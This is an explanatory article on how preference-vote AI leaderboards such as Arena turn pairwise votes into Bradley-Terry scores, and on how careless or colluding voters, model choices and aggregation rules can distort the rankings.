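# Manipulation of AI rankings that rest on preference instead of right answers

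## What is preference-based evaluation and how do votes become a ranking?

Preference-based evaluation scores artificial intelligence (AI) systems by asking a judge which of two responses is better, without a list of correct answers. The judge may be a person or another AI system. Evaluators use the method mostly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and usually publish the results as a ranking. The largest public platform of this kind is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where visitors compare anonymous models and vote.

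### Questions with an answer key, and requests without one

The older method works like a school exam. An evaluator gives every model the same questions, compares the answers with a key and reports the share that are correct. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, works this way. So does HumanEval, a programming test in which a model's code passes if it produces the required outputs. Both tests have ground truth, which is an answer or outcome that is fixed independently of the judge and that anyone can check a response against. Graders with different tastes will therefore give the same response the same score.

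Now suppose someone asks for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose mother has died. One model writes three plain sentences, and another writes a full page with a gap for a personal memory. Either letter might suit, depending on the colleague and the sender, so there is no answer key for deciding which is better. Much of what people ask of chatbots, from short stories to career advice, also has no single right answer.

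*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that launched the platform, began with the problem that it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the platform's methods, gave a fuller case against fixed exams. Closed questions miss the flexible back-and-forth of real use. Test questions leak into the text used to train models, so a high score may reflect memorization. Tests also become too easy to separate the best models. For many complex tasks, a definitive answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

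Only some of these problems are reasons to use voting. Leaks and easy questions come from using a fixed question list, and new questions would fix them even if answers were still graded against a key. Chiang and colleagues mention weekly programming contests, for example, which supply new problems with checkable answers. An evaluator has to give up ground truth only when requests are open-ended. Arena made both changes at once, taking new prompts from its visitors and letting the same visitors decide which response was better.

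### How Arena grew

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS, a research collective. Its first table, dated 3 May 2023, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes gathered in about a week. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, ranked first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from roughly 90,000 users.

In September 2024, Chatbot Arena moved to its own website, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). The researchers turned it into a company in 2025, when, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, it had a million monthly visitors. It took its present name, Arena, in January 2026.

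Arena is now far larger. On 29 June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Those totals cover the whole platform, which also ranks systems that make images and video, search the web or build websites. The main table for text chat is smaller, with 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

### One battle, from prompt to table

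A battle is one comparison of two anonymous models' responses to the same prompt. Arena's *How It Works* describes the steps. A visitor types any prompt, such as the request for the condolence letter. The site picks two models and shows their responses without names. The visitor reads both and votes by choosing one. In the version that Chiang and colleagues described, a visitor could also keep chatting until one model seemed better, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the two letters only after the vote.

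Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because a crowd of strangers cannot easily share one grading standard. The models' names are hidden to keep brand loyalty from affecting the result. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not affect the ranking if they are cast after the names appear or in the mode where visitors pick the two models themselves.

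Under the platform's rulebook, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles involve only public models. In the others, a visitor may see an unreleased model under a codename. Developers, the companies or groups that build models and submit them for ranking, use these battles to compare variants before a launch. A public model enters the ranking once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

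Before computing scores, Arena removes conversations in which a model reveals its identity and, since September 2025, votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and that in May it began counting those votes. Voters in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores for text and several other leaderboards.

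### From votes to scores

Ranking models by win rate alone would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena first dealt with this by borrowing Elo ratings from chess. The Elo method adjusts both players' ratings slightly after each game, based on the result, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, who can improve with practice, but most language models stay the same after release, and Arena has the full record of votes. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, therefore replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per model.

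If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a voter prefers A as

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%. Only the gap between a and b matters, so adding the same number to every model's strength changes no prediction.

Nobody can observe the strengths directly. Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. With two models the arithmetic is short. Say A wins 580 of 1,000 battles against B, and call A's chance of winning a single battle p. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability of that record is

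580 × ln p + 420 × ln(1 − p)

and this is largest when p is 0.58. Putting 0.58 into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a − b = ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32.

With 427 models, the computer adds up one such expression for every pair that has met, then adjusts all the strengths together until the total is as high as possible. Ties count as half a win and half a loss. They are common. Arena also offers a table without them, where the vote counts are about a quarter lower. Because some pairs meet more often than others, the calculation gives less weight to each vote on the more frequent pairs.

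The fit can predict results between models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 58% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, the gaps between their scores add up, and the fit predicts that A will beat C about 66% of the time. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair, though the predictions are only as good as the assumption that a single number can describe what voters like about a model.

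The last step changes the units. An Arena score is a Bradley-Terry strength put on the scale of chess ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × strength

The multiplier is about 174 for strengths in natural logarithms, so the strength gap of 0.32 in the example becomes 56 points. Arena describes the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is correct for strengths in base-10 logarithms, and calls it "purely cosmetic". Adding 1,000 makes the scores look like chess ratings. A score of 1,500 has meaning only in comparison with other scores in the same table.

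### How close the models are, and how sure the scores

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's 1st-ranked model had a win rate of 58% against its 20th, which corresponds to a gap of 56 rating points. There are 19 steps between those two places, so neighbouring models were about 3 points apart on average. A model with a 3-point lead wins 50.4% of battles, a difference no visitor could notice by using the two models.

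The scores have since moved closer together. On 18 November 2026, Arena's 1st model scored 1,526 and its 20th scored 1,487. That 39-point gap means the 1st model would be expected to win about 56% of battles against the 20th. Neighbouring models were about 2 points apart on average. Four days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points, which corresponds to 51 wins in every 100 battles against the runner-up.

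With gaps of this size, chance matters a great deal. Arena prints a confidence interval beside each score, such as 1,487 ± 4. LMArena's public ranking code computes the interval at the 95% level in its worked example. At that level, if Arena collected its votes again many times, from the same kinds of visitors with the same kinds of prompts, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would produce. The interval therefore measures luck in the sample. It does not account for dishonest or careless votes, and a large enough batch of them would make it narrower.

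The size of the interval follows from the number of votes. Take a model with 3,000 votes, all against one opponent of equal and known strength:

- The standard error of its win rate is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points.
- A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.8 percentage points.
- Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of Arena score.
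- The score is therefore uncertain by about 12 points either way.

The real calculation is more complicated, because opponents differ in strength and their own scores are estimates. Even so, models with between 3,000 and 3,200 votes in the November table have intervals of 11 or 12 points either way, close to the result of the simple calculation. Neighbouring models in the table are 2 or 3 points apart, so an uncertainty of 12 points either way covers several places. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes, so the model in the example would need roughly 50,000 votes to get down to 3 points either way.

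Arena deals with this by publishing two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders the models by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of rivals whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. In the November table, the 20th model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a spread from 11th to 32nd, even though it had more than 41,000 votes. The leader's spread ran from 1st to 3rd. A reported climb from 14th to 11th may therefore reflect only a new batch of votes.

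### The parts of the process open to influence

A published score depends on many people's choices, and some of those people care where a particular model ranks. They can influence six parts of the process.

- The voters. Arena invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) starts from the possibility that a visitor works out which model wrote a response and then votes for a favourite regardless of quality.
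- The submitted models. Developers choose what to enter, and the rules let them test several variants before making any of them public. Hays and colleagues point out that a second copy of the same model receives its own random draw of votes, and so a second chance of a lucky score.
- The prompts. Visitors write them, and the mix decides which abilities count. When Arena began to include battles from ordinary chats, the mix shifted towards longer and harder requests and towards programming.
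- The responses. A developer can train a model to write at greater length, to use more headings and lists or to take a warmer tone, and voters may reward any of these apart from the substance.
- The judges. Some evaluations replace the public with an AI judge, a language model that chooses between responses or grades them. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests with fixed lists of open-ended questions, have used OpenAI's GPT-4 in this role, which makes one model's preferences the standard for all the others.
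- The rule that combines the votes. Someone has to decide how much a tie is worth, which votes to discard and which biases to correct. In the version of the November table without ties, the leader's score is 1,550 instead of 1,526, although no visitor had changed a vote.

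## Without an answer key, how can a bad judgement be told from an honest one?

If an examiner marks 17 × 6 = 102 as wrong, anyone can redo the sum and correct the mark without knowing who made the mistake or why. Nobody can correct a vote between two letters of condolence this way. Suppose three visitors to Arena vote for the plainer letter. The first read both letters and prefers plain ones. The second pressed the left-hand button just to find out which models had written them. The third works for the company whose model wrote the plain letter, and recognised its style. All three leave the same record, and any of them could be a sincere voter whose taste most people do not share.

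Adding up more votes does not help. Say model A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against model B. At least three explanations fit that total exactly:

- Everyone voted sincerely, and 60% of people prefer A. The gap between the models is then 70 points of Arena score.
- A third of the voters chose at random, and 65% of the others prefer A. The gap is 108 points.
- A tenth of the voters choose B whatever it writes, and two-thirds of the others prefer A. The gap is 120 points.

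A million more votes from the same crowd would give the same 60%, and the three explanations would fit as well as before.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that moving from objective to subjective evaluation makes new forms of failure possible. The paper demonstrates only one, deliberate voting for or against a chosen model. Its broader claim needs a comparison with tests that have an answer key, because developers and evaluators have found ways to spoil those too.

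### Tests with an answer key also fail

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test made from 500 real faults in open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some hidden tests required details that were missing from the description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

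Some of the problems and their answers had also evidently leaked into models' training data. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

Embedding leaderboards have a subtler weakness, because a model's rank can depend on the wording of its instructions. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Many accept a short written instruction with each task, and the developer may choose its wording. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six models with about 40 sensible instructions on each of 11 tasks. Giving one model its best instructions while its rivals kept their usual ones lifted it from fifth place to third. When a favoured model got its best instructions and every rival got its worst,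 any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. A real developer controls only its own model's instructions, so this second result is an upper limit.

People can therefore game a ranking even when it has an answer key, but the key changes how they can do it and how others can find out. On SWE-bench Verified, a developer could gain by training on leaked answers, and on the embedding leaderboard by picking a favourable instruction. In both cases the model still had to produce the output that earned the mark. In a ranking based on votes, somebody can change the marks without changing the model.

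The more important difference is that a bad vote is harder to detect than a faulty test problem. OpenAI's engineers could point to the line of code that rejected a correct repair, and any programmer could run it and see this. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen only had to run the models again. An evaluator who finds a faulty problem can drop it and rescore every model on the rest, but there is no equivalent step for votes. An auditor could show the two letters to ten new people, but even if seven preferred the long one, the original vote for the plain one might still be honest.

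This advantage is limited, because an answer key makes errors possible to find but somebody still has to look for them. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, and they missed the flaws that later reviewers found. The effect of leaked answers is also hard to undo, because nobody can work out what a model would have scored without them. OpenAI responded by recommending a different test.

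### What careless votes do to a ranking

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sorted doubtful votes into three kinds. Apathetic voters choose at random because nothing rewards them for taking care. Adversarial voters want a particular model to rise in the rankings. Arbitrary votes come from people trying their best on a question where the two responses are hard to tell apart.

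To measure the effect of apathetic voting, researchers took 55,000 published Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranking. They tracked three arbitrarily chosen models. With 10% of the votes replaced, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st and one stayed at 21st. When the same share of votes deliberately favoured the tracked model instead, each of the three rose at least four places.

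The five-place shifts look more like luck in a small sample than a steady push, since one model rose and another fell by the same amount. The dataset had only about 1,700 appearances per model, far fewer than most leading models have on Arena today, and this sort of luck shrinks with more votes. Random votes are as likely to help a model as to hurt it, so they mostly pull the scores closer together and should leave the order roughly as it was. Carelessness does more lasting damage when hurried voters tend to press the left-hand button or pick whichever response looks longer, because their errors then add up instead of cancelling.

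Zhao and colleagues could find no study of why people vote on such sites, so they could not estimate how many voters are careless. They also doubted that anyone could remove careless votes one at a time, since each looks like an arbitrary one. Judging voters over many votes seemed more promising to them, on the theory that people who disagree about single responses still tend to agree about which models are better overall. Asking voters to write a reason might also discourage careless clicks.

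### How far careful judges agree

If careful people nearly always agreed, a careless vote would stand out. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa and alpha, which equal 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who cared about the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared two models' responses to questions such as how to improve the education system, judging them separately on criteria including reasoning, organisation and writing style. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and the gap in ability between the models made little difference to it. Four students are a small group, but their low agreement was not due to apathy.

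Other recent studies find more agreement, depending on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of responses for dementia caregivers, with a kappa of 0.52. Kappa rose to 0.78 for one comparison between a specially trained model and a plainly weaker one. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed on 56% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, even though all of them had passed two attention checks. Agreement is therefore lowest when the question is a matter of taste or the responses are close in quality, and neighbouring models at the top of Arena are very close in quality.

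*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of disagreement between raters. Six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the alpha among five of them was 0.47. In 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore be about whether a difference is big enough to pick a winner.

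The researchers had left out the sixth person, who agreed with the other five less than they agreed with one another. This is common practice and may have been right. But the judgements alone cannot show whether this person was careless or liked different answers, and removing someone for disagreeing will make the remaining raters look more consistent.

Experts can agree more closely when they know what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support on defined qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a response soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it helped the user see the problem differently. Crowd workers can agree much less with trained judges. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared paid crowd workers with the human coders used in 14 published papers, and the average alpha between the two groups was 0.199.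 AI models came closer to the coders, at 0.329. The task was to label texts using categories defined in a written guide, so the figures are better evidence of what training and instructions can do than of how people choose between chatbots.

Using experts as judges does not provide an answer key either. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that experts' disagreements can reflect real differences in interpretation, and that an evaluator who treats them as errors loses information. A nurse and a lawyer may both be right to prefer different answers to the same question about a hospital complaint.

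### Who votes

Who votes matters as well as how carefully they vote. Arena's voters are self-selected, and its operators do not know whether they resemble the people who use chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built a ranking called HUMAINE to test how much this matters, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant picked a topic, exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models and then judged them.

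Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

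Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close in score to rank reliably and each group supplied only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. But the political and ethnic groups were about as large as the age groups, and the models' ranks moved roughly half as much across them, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect of age. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels are better than open crowds.

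Evidence is mixed on whether different groups of people prefer different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that groups in Arena's data differed substantially in which of two models they preferred. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which asked for judgements of marketing ideas, found that people between 25 and 64 rated models similarly. The youngest and oldest participants seemed to differ more, but each of those groups gave fewer than 200 judgements. The models in that test were also close together, which left little to disagree about.

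Bad votes are harder to filter out when groups of honest voters have different preferences. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a defence that assumes honest users have similar preferences, and flags a voter whose choices would occur less than 1% of the time under the usual pattern. Even if everyone shared the same tastes, about one honest voter in a hundred would be flagged. A 60-year-old whose tastes differ from those of a mostly young crowd would be at higher risk.

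The same paper describes a trade-off in choosing judges. An evaluator can control the qualifications, background and incentives of known raters, but an open crowd gives results closer to everyday use. The paper cites earlier research in which crowd workers and school teachers rated the same kind of computer-written text very differently.

### Checking judges without knowing the right answer

The simplest remedy is to mix in some seeded questions, which are comparisons with a known answer, such as a pair in which one response gets a sum wrong or replies to a different question. Someone who votes at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such pairs right. Seeded questions are good at catching people who vote without reading, but a dishonest voter can answer the obvious pairs correctly and lie on the rest. They are also hard to use on Arena, where visitors bring their own prompts and would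 notice a question they had not asked.

Statisticians have a method that needs no known answers. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that estimates the correct answers and each rater's accuracy at the same time. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives the right answer, using those guesses.
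3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the loop settles on accuracies of 90% for Ruth and 60% each for two other raters, on items with two possible answers. Ruth says A and the others say B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

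so A is right with a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote by two to one.

This method works well for questions such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. It assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters make mistakes independently. With preferences, a rater whose taste differs from the majority's will look inaccurate and lose influence. If ten raters copy one another, they will all look very accurate. The method also needs several people to judge the same item, but each battle on Arena normally has a single voter.

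Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, found a way to avoid punishing people simply for being in a minority. His Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

score = ln (share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn a separate score for accurate predictions. An answer does well if it is more common than the group expected, whether or not it is the most popular.

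The reasoning depends on people taking their own opinion as a clue to what others think, a habit psychologists have observed many times. Suppose people who like plain letters guess that 40% of voters share their taste, and people who like long letters guess that only 25% prefer plain ones. Someone who likes plain letters will expect the average prediction for "plain" to be too low, and so will expect "plain" to turn out surprisingly common. Someone who likes long letters will expect the same of "long". Each therefore has a reason to answer honestly before the results are known. If 40% in fact choose the plain letter, the average prediction is 30%. "Plain" then scores ln(0.40/0.30), or +0.28, and "long" scores −0.13, so the minority answer scores higher because the majority underestimated how common it was.

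Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the method changes how people answer. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so any claim to recognise them was false. Some participants could win $25 for a high truth-serum score, while others had the same chance of winning $25 by lottery. Those scored by the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the lottery group and about as many real ones, even when they were also paid 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

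The participants had heard that an MIT professor had invented a method that rewards honesty, and some may simply have believed it. But in another experiment, people who were paid based on their scores, with no explanation, still made fewer false claims as the survey went on. Weaver and Prelec acknowledged that real people do not form predictions as neatly as the theory requires, and that honesty is only one of the stable ways for a group to behave.

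Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) have since used the same score to train AI, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They asked a model the same true-or-false question many times and rewarded answers that were surprisingly common. The share of answers the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%. The conditions suited the theory unusually well because the "respondents" were samples from a single model and so began with the same beliefs, unlike a crowd of strangers.

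### A payment for honest votes

Peer prediction methods pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. In the original version, published by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, a rater earns more when their report helps to predict what another rater will say. If everyone else is honest, a rater earns the most by being honest too, even though nobody learns the truth. Chen, Feng and Yu designed a simple rule of this kind for choices between two items in *Carrot and Stick* (2024).

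In a hypothetical example, three voters judge three models, A, B and C. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. The example assumes that the models have one order of quality, which is the same for every voter but which nobody can see. All six possible orders are equally likely, and each voter picks the better model 80% of the time. Ana prefers A to B.

- Given her own judgement, there is an 80% chance that A really is better than B.
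- If A is better than B, then C is also better than B in two of the three possible orders. If A is worse than B, C is better than B in only one of three. The chance that C is better than B is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 60%.
- Ben is right 80% of the time, so he will choose C over B with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%.
- The same steps give a 44% chance that Cleo will choose C over A.

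If Ana likes A more than B, a third model will probably beat B more often than it beats A. The rule rewards her for reports that fit this pattern.

| Ana's report | She gains 2 points if | She loses 2 points if | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better (honest) | Ben chooses C over B (56%) | Cleo chooses C over A (44%) | +0.24 |
| B is better (a lie) | Ben chooses B over C (44%) | Cleo chooses A over C (56%) | −0.24 |

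Voting at random earns nothing on average. If all three voters agree to press the first button every time, they also earn nothing, because Ana matches both Ben and Cleo and the two payments cancel. Chen and colleagues proved that when all voters use the same rule to turn their opinions into votes, no rule pays more than honesty. Reversing every vote pays equally well, but nobody has a reason to prefer it.

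There is little evidence from real people. Lehmann (2024) reviewed this family of methods and concluded that most are too complicated to explain to participants, which makes them hard to test. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports an experiment in which online workers told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for peer prediction payments.

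### How a group can defeat the payment

Now suppose the three voters all support B and agree beforehand to rank B first, C second and A last. Ana votes for B over A, Ben for B over C and Cleo for C over A, whatever they actually think of the responses. Ana matches Ben and differs from Cleo, so she is certain to gain 2 points. Ben and Cleo get zero under the same rule. The group averages 0.67 points each, nearly three times what honest voters would average, and no member could score higher by breaking the agreement. If Ana were an honest stranger who happened to be matched with Ben and Cleo, she would lose 2 points for saying she preferred A.

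Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements may earn voters more than honesty, but consider them unlikely because they require complex coordination. Here, the whole plan fits in one short message. The supporters may not even need to coordinate, because a lie earns only 0.48 points less on average than an honest vote, and someone who cares about B's rank may gladly accept that loss. The proof assumes that voters want only the payment.

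Better payment rules can make collusion harder but cannot eliminate it. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that if all the raters can conspire and compensate one another, no rule based on their reports can keep them honest. Its solutions require some limit on who can collude or how well they can coordinate. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) works out how many dishonest participants a related scheme can withstand when people submit programs that sort data into two classes. The dishonest share must stay below half if the honest programs are as accurate as possible, and the limit falls as the honest programs become less accurate. For example, if the best possible program errs 10% of the time on each class and the honest ones err 30% of the time, the dishonest share must stay below a third.

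### Why differences in taste weaken the payment

The rule can also fail when nobody is dishonest. Ana's calculation assumed that she, Ben and Cleo all judged by the same hidden order. Suppose instead that 70% of voters share one order and the other 30% share its exact opposite. A voter in the majority who knows this can expect 0.10 points for an honest vote, down from 0.24. A voter in the minority can expect to lose 0.10 points by voting honestly and to gain 0.10 by lying. The rule now rewards the minority for imitating the majority, which would make the final ranking look more unanimous than the voters' opinions are.

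Real tastes are seldom exact opposites, so the true effect should be milder. Chen and colleagues tried their rule on a Japanese survey in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They picked 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent at least five minutes on their answers, most of whom had grown up in the same parts of Japan. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive payment with honest rankings, compared with about half with random ones. The rule also worked reasonably well in other groups, but the researchers expect it to work less well where opinion is polarised, such as among phone buyers, some of whom want the newest features while others want a cheap phone that is easy to use.

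## How firmly does a set of votes fix a ranking?

Even if every visitor to Arena reads both responses carefully and votes honestly, a model's rank can change when the platform adds or retires another model, or when a few votes are missing. How easily this happens depends on the rule that combines the votes and on how closely matched the models are.

### One number for every voter and every prompt

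The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each AI model has a single strength, which is the same for all voters and prompts. It also assumes that the odds of one model beating another depend only on their strengths, not on other factors such as how alike they are.

Real preferences can run in circles. Voters might prefer model A to model B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training AI on human preferences, explains that circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must also score higher than C, so no set of scores can reproduce the circle.

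Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be a minor problem in Arena's votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined an early Arena dataset and found that GPT-4 beat each of the other selected models head to head, although the votes broke stricter rules of consistency. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured how much information is lost when each model gets a single score. On 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models, the loss was 0.0034 bits per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. By a standard approximation, chance alone would produce a loss of about 0.002 bits per vote in a sample this size.

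The assumption fails more clearly for related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, probably because near-copies differ in only a few details and voters judge them on those. Correcting for the effect barely changed the ranking, but the effect matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one.

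### Different crowds can produce identical votes

A larger difficulty is that a single score describes an average voter who may not exist. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, illustrate this with two imaginary crowds judging six models:

- In the divided crowd, 60% of voters rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order.
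- In the mixed crowd, every voter puts F fourth, and opinions about the other five models vary from person to person.

Haghtalab and colleagues chose the mixed crowd's opinions so that votes on every pair of models split 60 to 40, as in the divided crowd. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks A first and F last in both. If people try the top three models, everyone in the mixed crowd will find their favourite among them, but 40% of the divided crowd will find only the three models they like least.

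An evaluator cannot tell the two crowds apart by collecting more votes of the same kind. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that an evaluator cannot identify the mix of tastes among voters from comparisons of two responses, and needs people to rank three or more.

Two studies suggest that Arena's voters have widely differing preferences, though both probably overstate the differences. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It counted a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. The overall ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered more than 96%. But the set covers a vote if any one of its rankings does, so a ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover nearly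 every vote. The differences between languages are more informative. xAI's Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last in votes from the language family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) built a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. For about 70% of them, the correlation with the overall ranking was below 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this must be noise, because one person's votes are spread over many models and provide little evidence about how to rank them.

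### How a third model can reverse the order of two

When voters disagree, the Bradley-Terry model has to strike some kind of balance between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the balance it strikes is a Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter places below it. The candidate with the most points over all voters comes first. Ordering candidates this way is the same as ordering them by their average win rate against all the others:

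Borda score of A = average, over every other model, of the share of voters who prefer A to it

The proof assumes unlimited votes and equally frequent pairings. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the prediction were too low, raising the model's strength would make the recorded votes more probable, so the fit would not be the best one. When all pairs meet equally often, a stronger model always has a higher predicted win rate. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by average win rate.

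A model's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose six of ten voters prefer model B to model A. If these are the only two models in the table, B wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 70 points of Arena score. Now add model C. The six voters who prefer B rank the models B, A, C, and the other four rank them A, C, B. A's average win rate is now 70% and B's is still 60%, so A leads.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Share of comparisons won |
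|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| B | 6 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | – | 20% |

A has passed B, although no voter has changed their mind about which is better. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results puts A ahead by about 53 points. That gap implies that A would win 58% of its battles with B, but it actually wins 40%.

A reasonable defence of ranking A above B is that A is the safer choice for a group that must share one model, since everyone prefers A to C, while four voters put B last. But most readers take "A is above B" to mean that people prefer A to B, which is not true here. A test with an answer key avoids this problem, because a model that answers 83% of MMLU's questions correctly gets the same score whichever other models take the test.

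The effect would vanish if one strength per model described the votes perfectly, so its size on Arena has to be measured. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Claude, and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. Individual models moved by up to four places. Removing a family also removes thousands of votes, which adds noise, so the researchers repeated the test by removing the same number of votes at random. The noise explained some of the movement but not all of it. Platforms add and retire models all the time, so such shifts can happen without bad intent, though a developer could also enter a model to cause one.

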